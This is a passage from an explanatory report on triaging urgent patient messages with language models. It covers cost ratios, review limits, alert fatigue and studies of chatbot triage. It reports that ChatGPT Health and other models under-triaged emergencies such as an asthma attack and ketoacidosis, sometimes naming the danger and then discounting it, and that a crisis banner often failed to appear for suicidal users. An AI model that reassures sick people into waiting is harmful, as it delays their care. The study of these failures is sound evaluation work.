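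The LLMs returned only a label, so a clinic has no probability to compare with 2%. Each model's threshold depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, and a clinic using that prompt can only choose among six fixed trade-offs between missed urgent messages and false alarms. The clinic can still calculate net benefit by treating a yes/no label as a probability of 1 or 0, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* does.

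All five neurologists agreed on 384 messages, of which 13 were urgent. The last three columns of the table below give the net benefit over the whole set, in catches, at three possible cost ratios.

| Choice | Caught, of 13 | False alarms, of 371 | Miss = 2 false alarms | Miss = 10 | Miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9 | 8 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 22 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
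| GPT-5 | 13 | 48 | −11.0 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| Flag everything | 13 | 371 | −172.5 | −24.1 | 5.6 |

Replacing GPT-OSS 20B with GPT-5 Mini catches 4 more urgent messages but adds 14 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if one miss is worse than 3.5 false alarms. Replacing GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 adds 26 false alarms and catches no more urgent messages, so it is never worthwhile on these labels.

These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. If GPT-5 Mini's true sensitivity were 75%, it would still have a 2.4% chance (0.75^13) of catching 13 urgent messages in a row. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at its lower end, so the interval for 13 out of 13 extends down to about 75%. A model would have to catch 72 in a row to raise that lower limit to 95%. Moura Junior and colleagues planned for at least 15 urgent messages and calculated that about 15 would give them only a 45% chance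 of showing that a model's sensitivity was at least 95% rather than 80%.

The figure of 3.5 false alarms per catch is just as uncertain. GPT-OSS 20B missed 4 of 13 urgent messages, and the interval for its miss rate runs from 9% to 61%. Even if the false alarm counts were exact, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 12. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should still take the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a commuter would take the bus that has been faster on average without waiting for statistical significance. That is reasonable when a clinic is choosing between two models it already has, but it doesn't help the clinic decide whether either model is safe enough to use.

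The choice of model changes when the neurologists label the messages by majority vote. All 503 messages are then included, and 60 of them are urgent. The table shows how many more false alarms come with each move to a model that catches more urgent messages.

| Change | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing → GPT-OSS 20B | 34 | 23 | 0.7 |
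| GPT-OSS 20B → GPT-4o | 19 | 36 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| GPT-5 → flag everything | 1 | 348 | 348 |

GPT-5 is now the best choice if a miss is 6 to 348 times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5 Mini was the best choice on the unanimous labels when that ratio was above 3.5, but it is never the best here. This is because it misses 13 of the 60 urgent messages, and GPT-4o catches six more than GPT-5 Mini does, with nine more false alarms.

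The unanimous labels favoured GPT-5 Mini because they left out the 119 messages on which the neurologists disagreed. GPT-5 flagged 93 of those messages as urgent, and GPT-5 Mini flagged 62. Of GPT-5's 95 false alarms under the majority labels, 47 were messages that one or two of the five neurologists had also called urgent. A clinic might not mind false alarms on messages that some specialists also consider urgent.

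The neurologists also disagreed more often than the study's headline figure suggests. Their kappa was at least 0.80 on 50 practice messages, but the published counts imply that it was at most about 0.58 on the 503, if all five labelled every message. The likelihood ratios in the text also don't match the study's tables. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of urgent messages left unflagged divided by the share of non-urgent messages left unflagged. Moura Junior and colleagues report that it was at most 0.17 for every model, but the tables imply 0.46 for GPT-OSS 20B, which missed 26 of the 60 urgent messages.

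Newer models have not settled this question. The 2026 rankings by Gatto and colleagues don't include counts of catches and false alarms, but Basu and colleagues' results on Medicaid patients' text messages do. GPT-5.5 found 53 of 165 hazards with 252 false alarms. Flagging all 2,000 messages would have found the other 112 hazards but added 1,583 false alarms, or about 14 for each additional hazard. Anyone who thinks a missed hazard is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer flagging everything to using GPT-5.5 with the prompt tested, if staff could handle that many flags.

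### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio of 50 can't be looked up, so someone has to estimate it. The usual method is to ask clinicians how many unnecessary actions they would accept to find one real case. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 10%. A clinic could ask its nurses how many pages they would answer to find one emergency.

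A clinic can also calculate the ratio from its parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm takes six minutes of a nurse's time, the delay from a missed urgent message causes serious harm in one case in 20, and the clinic would spend 100 hours of nursing time to prevent one such harm. Preventing one miss is then worth 100/20 = 5 hours, or 50 false alarms. If the delay caused serious harm in only one case in 200, the ratio would be 5 and the threshold 17%. The weak point is the estimate of harm from delay, which few clinics have measured.

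A miss therefore does much less harm than the illness itself, because it adds only the harm of the delay. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* allows for this in a study of palliative care by counting only what an alert adds to what clinicians would have done anyway. The ratio also depends on how the label is used, so the same model needs a higher threshold for sending patients to an emergency department than for moving messages up a queue.

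Since any single ratio is a guess, it's better to test a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30%, chosen in advance. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at the 5% threshold and 2.3 at the 30% threshold. A model that does best throughout such a range is a safe choice even if the clinicians never agree on a ratio.

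### Who should choose

Developers often decide how many false alarms one catch is worth without noticing. A common default is the threshold that maximises Youden's index, sensitivity + specificity − 1. This treats one missed urgent message as being as bad as (1 − prevalence) / prevalence false alarms, where prevalence is the share of messages that are urgent. That is about 32 false alarms if 3% of messages are urgent and 4 if 20% are, although a missed emergency is no less harmful in a clinic that gets more of them.

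At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, developers let the clinical team choose the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they show clinicians a table of possible thresholds with the number of alerts, positive predictive value and sensitivity of each. In a hypothetical example covering ten months, one threshold gives 72 alerts and finds 39 of 205 patients, while another gives 494 alerts and finds 154. Clinicians can judge these figures much more easily than a ratio of abstract costs. They can also calculate the ratio from the table, since the second threshold finds 115 more patients and raises 307 more false alarms, or about 2.7 for each extra patient.

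The people who answer the alerts should have a say, because they know how disruptive an interruption is and will ignore a system they find useless. But false alarms burden them, while missed urgent messages mostly harm patients, so a team of overworked nurses choosing alone has a reason to set the threshold too high. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* lists patients' values among the things a threshold should reflect, and a clinic could ask some of its patients how many needless phone calls they would accept for one emergency caught early. Managers may prefer safety to high scores on standard measures. At Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, the designers accepted lower scores for the sake of timely intervention, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

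### When staff can review only so many flags

Under the cost rule, a clinic flags every message above the threshold, even if there are 500 a day and one nurse to read them. If staff can't keep up, some flagged messages wait as long as they would have without the software.

The table shows how many of the epilepsy clinic's 60 urgent messages, out of 503, staff would reach on average if they could review only a fixed number of flags and took them in no particular order. It uses the majority labels.

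| Model | Messages flagged | Staff review 50 flags | Staff review 100 | Staff review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 57 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 97 | 24 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 112 | 24 | 47 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 154 | 19 | 38 | 59 |

If staff have time to review only 50 flags, GPT-OSS 20B is the best of the four models, despite having the lowest sensitivity, and GPT-5 is the worst. The order is reversed when staff can review every flag. A clinic that buys the most sensitive model without adding staff may therefore catch fewer urgent messages than it would with a less sensitive one.

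Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains under such limits the realised net benefit. They distinguish a hard limit, such as three free intensive care beds, from one that a hospital can exceed at extra cost, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. A message pool has the second kind of limit if an on-call doctor takes the overflow. The doctor's time costs more than the nurse's, so a message should need a higher probability of being urgent to reach the doctor.

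*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that a hospital unit agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores 20 intensive care patients six times a day, producing 120 scores a day. If staff will accept two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be worth acting on, the software can flag no more than 1.7% of the scores and needs a positive predictive value of at least 33%. A developer can then see early if a model won't be good enough.

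A review budget is easier to use with a model that gives probabilities, because staff can start with the highest scores instead of picking flagged messages at random. But the cutoff then changes with the workload. A message with a 5% chance of being urgent might be reviewed on a quiet Wednesday but not on the Monday after a holiday, though the patient is just as ill. If a clinic believes that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should review every message with at least about a 2% chance of being urgent. If it has staff only for messages above 10%, it is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad, and it can't review the messages between 2% and 10% that it believes it should.

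## Missed urgent messages: how they happen and what they cost

A missed urgent message harms the patient by delaying care. In a clinic, the message waits in a queue until somebody reads it. A chatbot answers at once, but its answer may persuade a sick person to wait. The harm depends on how fast the illness worsens and on what the patient would have done without the software.

### A message that waits in the queue

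The woman with the weak arm wrote to her clinic at 9 a.m. If a clot in her brain caused the weakness, doctors can usually give a clot-dissolving drug only in the first four and a half hours. If her symptoms began at 7 a.m., she has until 11:30 to reach a hospital, have a brain scan and get the drug. In the data that Rotenstein and colleagues examined, even the group with the fastest replies waited a median of 3.8 hours, so she would get her answer at about 12:50 p.m. Doctors can remove some clots through a catheter after the four and a half hours, but only in certain patients. If she woke up with the weakness, her position is worse, because doctors count from the last time she felt well, which may have been the evening before.

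Heart attacks and sepsis leave even less time. When a clot completely blocks an artery to the heart, hospitals aim to reopen it within about 90 minutes of the patient's first contact with medical staff. For septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse, international guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour of recognizing it. Both limits are measured from when a clinician becomes involved, so they don't include the hours that a message spent unread.

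For these illnesses, an ordinary portal reply usually comes too late, whether or not software has sorted the inbox. Moving a message down the queue matters more for illnesses that worsen over a day or two. A clinic that reads messages in order will often read about an infected surgical wound in time, but if software ranks that message too low, it can go unread from Friday afternoon until Monday morning.

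Someone who reads a message late may also repeat the software's mistake. The arm message begins as a refill request and has no flag, so a busy nurse may deal with the refill and overlook the last line. Some messages get no written reply. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026) reports on Tang and co-authors' study of 3.6 million message threads at Mass General Brigham, in which 22.5% got no recorded reply from the care team. The study could not count calls, so staff may have phoned some of those patients.

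### Reassurance from a chatbot

Suppose someone with asthma is wheezing at two in the morning and can't decide whether to go to hospital. They ask a chatbot, which recommends seeing a doctor in the next day or two. If they would otherwise have gone to hospital, the answer keeps them at home during an attack that may be getting worse. If they would have stayed at home anyway, the answer does no extra harm, though a better one might have sent them to hospital.

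### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026, and a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe 30 invented cases from 21 fields of medicine. They wrote each case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results or vital signs. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 descriptions to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The physicians agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). They accepted only one level as right for half of the descriptions and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

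The researchers submitted each description 16 times, always in a new conversation. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the message included a misleading remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four levels and did not allow clarifying questions. At the time, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model.

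Of the 64 answers to clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, uses that figure, but the 64 answers concern only two illnesses. One is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old man who has used his inhaler four times without relief. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes. It can kill within days or sooner.

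ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 28 of its 32 answers about the asthma attack and 5 of its 32 about ketoacidosis, which together make up the 33 misses. Its explanations often identified the danger and then discounted it. One asthma answer correctly described the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the man's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, then argued that the findings did not prove respiratory failure and that he could still speak in full sentences.

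The team also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health did not rate the urgency too low in any of its 128 answers about them. Across all six illnesses, it did so in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. The share of real emergencies it misses depends on which emergencies its users have, so neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of that share. The test does give good evidence that this version mishandled one common illness nearly every time.

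Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that ChatGPT Health had trouble judging how long a patient could wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The borderline cases fit his account. When the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the later visit 72.7% of the time. Across all the borderline cases, only 3 of its 480 answers were less urgent than the physicians considered safe.

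### Suicidal statements

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven cases of people with suicidal thoughts, using two descriptions of each case and 16 variants of each description. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten.

For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared all 16 times when the researchers described only his symptoms. When they added normal blood results, it never appeared, although a normal thyroid test can't show whether someone will take an overdose. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had one in mind. It appeared for one of the six descriptions that included a method.

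The written answers were more consistent than the banner. For the man who had thought about pills, every answer in both versions recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians accepted. The failure was therefore in the immediate help the banner should have offered, which matters because two days is a long time for someone in that state. If a separate classifier controls the banner, a list of normal results may have made it less sensitive to the one sentence that should have triggered it, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

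*Large language models for late-life depression* also found incomplete crisis responses. Graders judged the crisis response complete in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### Was the test fair?

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas in the test it had to give its assessment after a single message. OpenAI added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product's safety.

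Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, too easy, because its descriptions were clear and complete, while real patients leave symptoms out and sometimes misapply good advice. Both arguments are reasonable but support opposite conclusions, so researchers have to measure the effect of the format.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, did this with six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where most of them work. They gave the models the 60 original descriptions, using only the variant with a white man, no obstacle to care and no misleading remark. Then they rewrote each description in a patient's words without changing the facts,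 and had the models answer either in prose or with one letter. Two LLMs converted the prose answers into the four levels.

The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department. Where the two LLM judges disagreed on the total, it gives both counts. The ChatGPT Health column is calculated from the original study and covers all 16 variants.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, of 16 | Six models, original prompt, of 12 | Patient's words, prose answer, of 12 | Patient's words, one letter, of 12 |
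|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 3 | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The six models under-triaged in 17% of these answers with the original prompt and in 50% when they answered a patient's message in prose. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument, since its chatbot normally answers in prose. But the prose answers were better than their scores. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones at once, see a clinician that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check them. The four-level scale has no option for "today", and the judges had to ignore the conditional advice and score the main recommendation, so they marked these answers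 as advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

Someone with type 1 diabetes normally owns a glucose meter, and following that advice would take him to hospital if his readings were high. But he would have to follow it while thirsty and nauseated. Of all the prose answers, 60% were conditional plans of this kind, and 37% asked the patient a question. Neither study tested how the models would respond to the patient's reply, which OpenAI says is the part of the conversation that matters.

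Answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. A miss rate from a single prompt is therefore a weak basis for comparing products.

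The two teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team, who reviewed a sample of answers, did not accept that the man clearly needed the emergency department. If both asthma descriptions were treated as borderline, the only remaining misses would be the 5 in 32 answers about ketoacidosis. The original label seems right for the version with test results. People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which should lower their carbon dioxide, so guidelines treat a normal or raised level as a sign that the patient is tiring. The symptoms-only version is more debatable, and the six models kept placing it at a lower urgency in every format.

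### Results from other and later models

The closest thing to a retest used the original symptoms-only prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis, in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model available around the same time as ChatGPT Health, recommended emergency care every time for both conditions. ChatGPT Health had done so once in 16 for asthma, so the larger model did not share this particular fault. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care 7 times in 16 for asthma and 9 in 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the message included a misleading remark.

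Later models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 answers to high-risk questions, and 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 were not urgent enough. ChatGPT-5.5's rate was therefore 8% (95% interval about 3% to 19%). By August 2026, four of the six chatbots in Cai and colleagues' urology test were sending every emergency to hospital, but urology has few illnesses whose danger depends on a gradual loss of breath.

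Models more often overstate urgency than understate it. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the errors were overstatements, and with the ordinary prompt the models recognised the two emergency cases in every trial. The researchers then tried two prompts based on how people reason, which raised the share of self-care cases that the models recognised from 13% to between 25% and 30%. With those prompts, 1% to 2% of the answers to the emergency cases gave non-emergency advice. The increase is small and rests on two cases, but it shows how trying to reduce a chatbot's false alarms can introduce misses.

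### Which messages get missed

Triage rarely misses obvious emergencies. The harder cases are dangerous because they are likely to get worse. The man with asthma could still talk, and the man with ketoacidosis was still keeping down sips of water. Both conditions seemed tolerable at that moment, so a reader has to know how such cases develop to recognize the danger.

Reassuring details make missed emergencies more likely. ChatGPT Health sent the man with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 answers when it had only his symptoms, but in just 11 of 16 when it also had the blood results that confirmed the diagnosis. In some of the wrong answers, it cited his normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Normal blood results also made the suicide banner less likely to appear. Across all the clear cases, however, test results raised accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because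 reassuring results stopped the model from sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor.

Patients and their families also understate symptoms. In borderline cases, adding a misleading remark raised the share of answers that changed urgency level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the remarks made the answers less consistent more than they lowered their urgency. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The effect could still be serious when a message ends by explaining a symptom away, as in "I probably slept on it".

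Some dangerous symptoms take medical knowledge to recognise, which a system may lack even when it has a manual. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* describes a system for surgical patients that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Clinicians wrote 250 questions, and three of them judged the answers without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The best version got 96.8% of all the questions right but only 15 of the 20 emergencies (75%), despite instructions to send such patients for urgent help.

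It missed two of the 14 life-threatening questions, one about a suspected blood clot and one about sudden loss of feeling in an arm. Surgery and bed rest make clots more likely, and a clot that travels from the leg to the lungs can kill within minutes. A patient who mistakes the swelling from a clot for a normal part of recovery may stay in bed, which raises the risk further. Numbness in an arm can also seem normal after an operation, but it may mean a stroke or a blocked artery.

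The system did worse on less immediately dangerous emergencies, getting 3 of 6 right. These included an infected wound, a drain that had come out and vomiting that would not stop. A version without the knowledge graph missed the same two life-threatening cases and also got 3 of 6 right here. Adding the graph therefore made no difference to the results for emergencies in this test, unlike in Liu and colleagues' study of portal messages.

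Real patients also give software less information than the people who write test cases. The patients' text messages in Basu and colleagues' study averaged 28 words, compared with 39 in the messages that physicians scripted. The researchers blame colloquial language for the models' poor results, but brevity may also have contributed. A short message leaves out the duration, the severity and the other symptoms that would show a model, or a nurse, that something is wrong.

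### How the writing affects the human sorter

Nurses and medical assistants respond to the form of a message as well as its content. Tang and co-authors examined messages that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians between 2021 and 2023, and found that the clinician the patient had addressed replied in 32.0% of threads. Greeting the clinician by name, writing a longer message, using question marks or exclamation marks, and having a positive tone were each associated with more replies from that clinician. The reply rate was 18.7 percentage points lower for messages of three words or fewer, after adjustment. It was 26.8% for messages containing "please" and 33.8% for others, perhaps because people use the word for routine requests. Published summaries conflict on the effect of reading level. Medical Economics reports the most replies for messages at a sixth- to ninth-grade level, while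 epocrates reports no effect.

These habits affect some groups more than others. Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to hear from the clinician they had written to, after adjusting for their health, the practice and the time of the message. Differences in writing style accounted for 48% of that gap, or about 1.8 points, and differences in subject matter for 5.7%. Style accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with a high school education and those with a college degree. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds*, Tang, the lead author, says the pattern is understandable because staff have to judge messages quickly.

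A reply from the addressed clinician is a poor guide to urgency, since messages about nutrition, diet or weight got such replies most often, at 51.6%. The study shows that two patients with similar questions can reach different readers, but it cannot prove that style caused the difference. The woman with the weak arm opens her message with "Hello" and no name, and she seems to want a refill. Refill requests reached the addressed clinician only 19.6% of the time, so the doctor who knows about her atrial fibrillation will probably never see the message.

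Software could remove this bias by extracting the clinical facts before anyone reads the message. It could also learn the bias if developers train it on past decisions about which messages to forward. Labels based on the content of clinicians' replies, such as those in PMR-Bench, are less likely to teach it the bias.

### Sex and race

Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have no chest pressure, and doctors recognise attacks without it less readily. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, looked for a similar weakness in three online symptom checkers. In March 2026 they entered four invented cases into each checker, each case twice, once for a man called John and once for a woman called Jane, both in their forties. The table shows the results for the two cases of heart trouble. A higher rank means the checker rated a heart attack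 as more likely.

| Symptom checker | With chest pressure: man | With chest pressure: woman | Without: man | Without: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel Healthcare | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus AI | High probability | High probability | High probability | Moderate probability |
| Ada Health | 1st, 5 in 10 | 1st, 4 in 10 | 3rd, 6 in 100 | 5th, 3 in 100 |

Isabel ranked a heart attack lower for the woman than for the man when they had chest pressure, and higher when they did not. The clearest problem was in Docus AI's explanations. When neither patient had chest pressure, it wrote that such unusual symptoms occur especially in males when assessing the man, and especially in women when assessing the woman. It gave the man the higher probability and called immediate care crucial for him, while it called prompt evaluation important for her.

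Heart attacks are less common in women in their forties than in men of that age, so a lower probability for a woman may be correct. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the test should be whether her risk is high enough to need urgent care, whatever a man's would be. By that test, Ada did better than its rankings suggest, because it labelled heart attack an emergency for both patients. But a woman who sees hyperventilation listed first might stop reading before she reaches heart attack, which is fifth.

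The evidence for a systematic bias is weak. Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case once per patient and always tested the man first. Chatbots can change their advice between identical runs, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Cai and colleagues' test. That variation could easily produce differences of the size seen here, and Khan and Paasche-Orlow call their findings a source of hypotheses.

The ChatGPT Health test had many more answers and found no significant effect of sex or race. It under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, it under-triaged 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients, a gap that would occur fairly often by chance (p = 0.28).

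### How often people miss urgent messages

A fair comparison needs clinicians and software to read the same messages, but the ChatGPT Health test did not have clinicians do the chatbot's task. Basu and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. One physician would miss about 17% of the hazards that another had marked, while GPT-5.5 missed 68% of the hazards in the final labels. Differing definitions of a hazard may explain part of that gap.

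Unlike clinic staff, the physicians knew they were looking for hazards and had no queue of other patients. A nurse reading the same messages between phone calls will presumably miss more hazards, but finding out how many would require rereading messages that staff had treated as routine.

Careful reviewers also disagree about what counts as a miss. When Fraile Navarro's physician reconsidered 15 disputed answers from the models, the urgency level the physician thought appropriate fell within the original study's accepted range for only six. The test would have marked the physician wrong on the other nine, though these were unusually hard cases, picked because the labels conflicted.

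## False alarms and what they cost

A nurse who opens a flagged message and finds a question about a vaccination record loses a few minutes. One false alarm does almost no harm, but the system in the earlier example raises 97 of them to catch 27 urgent messages. That many false alarms take up staff time and delay other patients' messages. Staff can also learn not to hurry when a message is flagged. When software advises patients directly, the burden of false alarms falls on the patients.

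### Staff time

If a flag only moves a message up the queue, a false alarm takes almost no extra time, because somebody has to read and judge every message anyway. Apathy and colleagues call this task taxing even when a team shares the inbox.

A flag that pages a nurse takes much more staff time. If each false page takes six minutes (an invented figure), including the time to get back to the interrupted task, the 97 false alarms take 9.7 hours for every 1,000 messages, or about 22 minutes for each urgent message caught.

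Interrupting someone may also save little time compared with reordering the queue. In the stroke simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, where each scan took 30 minutes to read, radiologists who dropped their current scan to open a flagged one saved stroke patients up to 25 minutes more than radiologists who finished the current scan first. By the same reasoning, if a message takes four minutes and a nurse is already working through the inbox, interrupting the nurse would save about three minutes. Paging is therefore most useful when nobody is reading the inbox, such as at night.

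Reordering can work well on its own. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered radiologists' worklists cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

### Urgent messages behind false alarms

Reordering still delays some messages, because every message that moves up pushes others down. Without software, clinicians usually answer messages in the order they arrive, according to *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024). Suppose a nurse starts the morning with 100 messages and spends four minutes on each. The table shows the average wait before the nurse opens a message, assuming that the nurse reads flagged messages first and that urgent messages are spread evenly within both the flagged and unflagged groups.

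| Messages flagged, of 100 | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 h 18 min |
| 12 | 22 min | 3 h 42 min |
| 57 | 1 h 52 min | 5 h 12 min |
| 100 | 3 h 18 min | – |

Flagging 12 messages is a good tradeoff, because urgent messages that the software catches wait about three hours less, while those it misses wait 24 minutes more. The third row uses the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini put in the two most urgent classes in Zhou and Li's test. The model missed almost no urgent questions in that test, but if it flagged the same share of this inbox, an urgent message that it caught would wait nearly two hours behind false alarms.

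Messages also keep arriving while staff work. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled this for a radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan. In the simplest version, with no software,

average wait = reading time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. At 80% busy, the average wait is 40 minutes. Software with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity saves urgent scans about 36 minutes of that. (Another passage in the same paper puts the saving at about an hour, but that is longer than the whole wait.) If the software wrongly flagged half of the non-urgent scans instead of 11%, standard queueing formulas give a saving of about 29 minutes. The average wait for an urgent scan that the software missed would rise from 49 to 79 minutes. Once the software flags everything,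 it saves nothing.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a case as urgent can hurt urgent patients even if staff respond perfectly to every flag. In Mastrianni and colleagues' simulation, the benefit to stroke patients peaked when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without the target condition. Beyond that point, the delays from extra false alarms outweighed the benefit of catching more true cases.

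### Learning to ignore alarms

Alert fatigue adds to these delays because people respond less often when few alerts are real. Psychologists have shown this in the laboratory many times. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

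Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm warned them of faulty containers. Throughout the experiments, the alarm caught 80% of the faults and wrongly went off for 40% of the good containers. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. That share would also fall if a triage model were moved to a clinic with fewer urgent messages.

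In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was true, and they responded to almost all alarms when at least seven in ten were true. Responses varied widely among the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less: 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

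Ignoring those alarms was reasonable because participants lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm. When the penalties are equal, it makes sense to act only on alarms that are more likely true than false. In a clinic where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring a flag with a 10% chance of being real would be a serious mistake. The experiment can't show whether nurses would take the greater harm of a miss into account.

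The second experiment let participants check an alarm, which took about eight seconds, and almost nobody ignored alarms any more. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Checking reduced the amount of other work they did. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the same groups of the first experiment. The third experiment lengthened each check to 14 seconds, which changed little. The fourth added a third task, and participants again ignored most alarms when only one in ten was true.

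The second experiment is the closest match to a message pool, because a nurse can check a flagged message by reading it. It suggests that staff with time to spare will keep opening flagged messages even when most are false alarms, while the fourth experiment suggests that overloaded staff may not. However, the participants were students who worked for less than an hour, and nurses use the same software for years.

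### Monitors and pop-up alerts

Hospital monitors provide the best-known evidence from real care. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition needed action in intensive care, and only 1.0% on an ordinary ward. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach a patient after a potentially critical alarm went off with no staff in the room.

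| Alarms needing no action, same patient, previous two hours | Response time, ward | Response time, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 min | 2.8 min |
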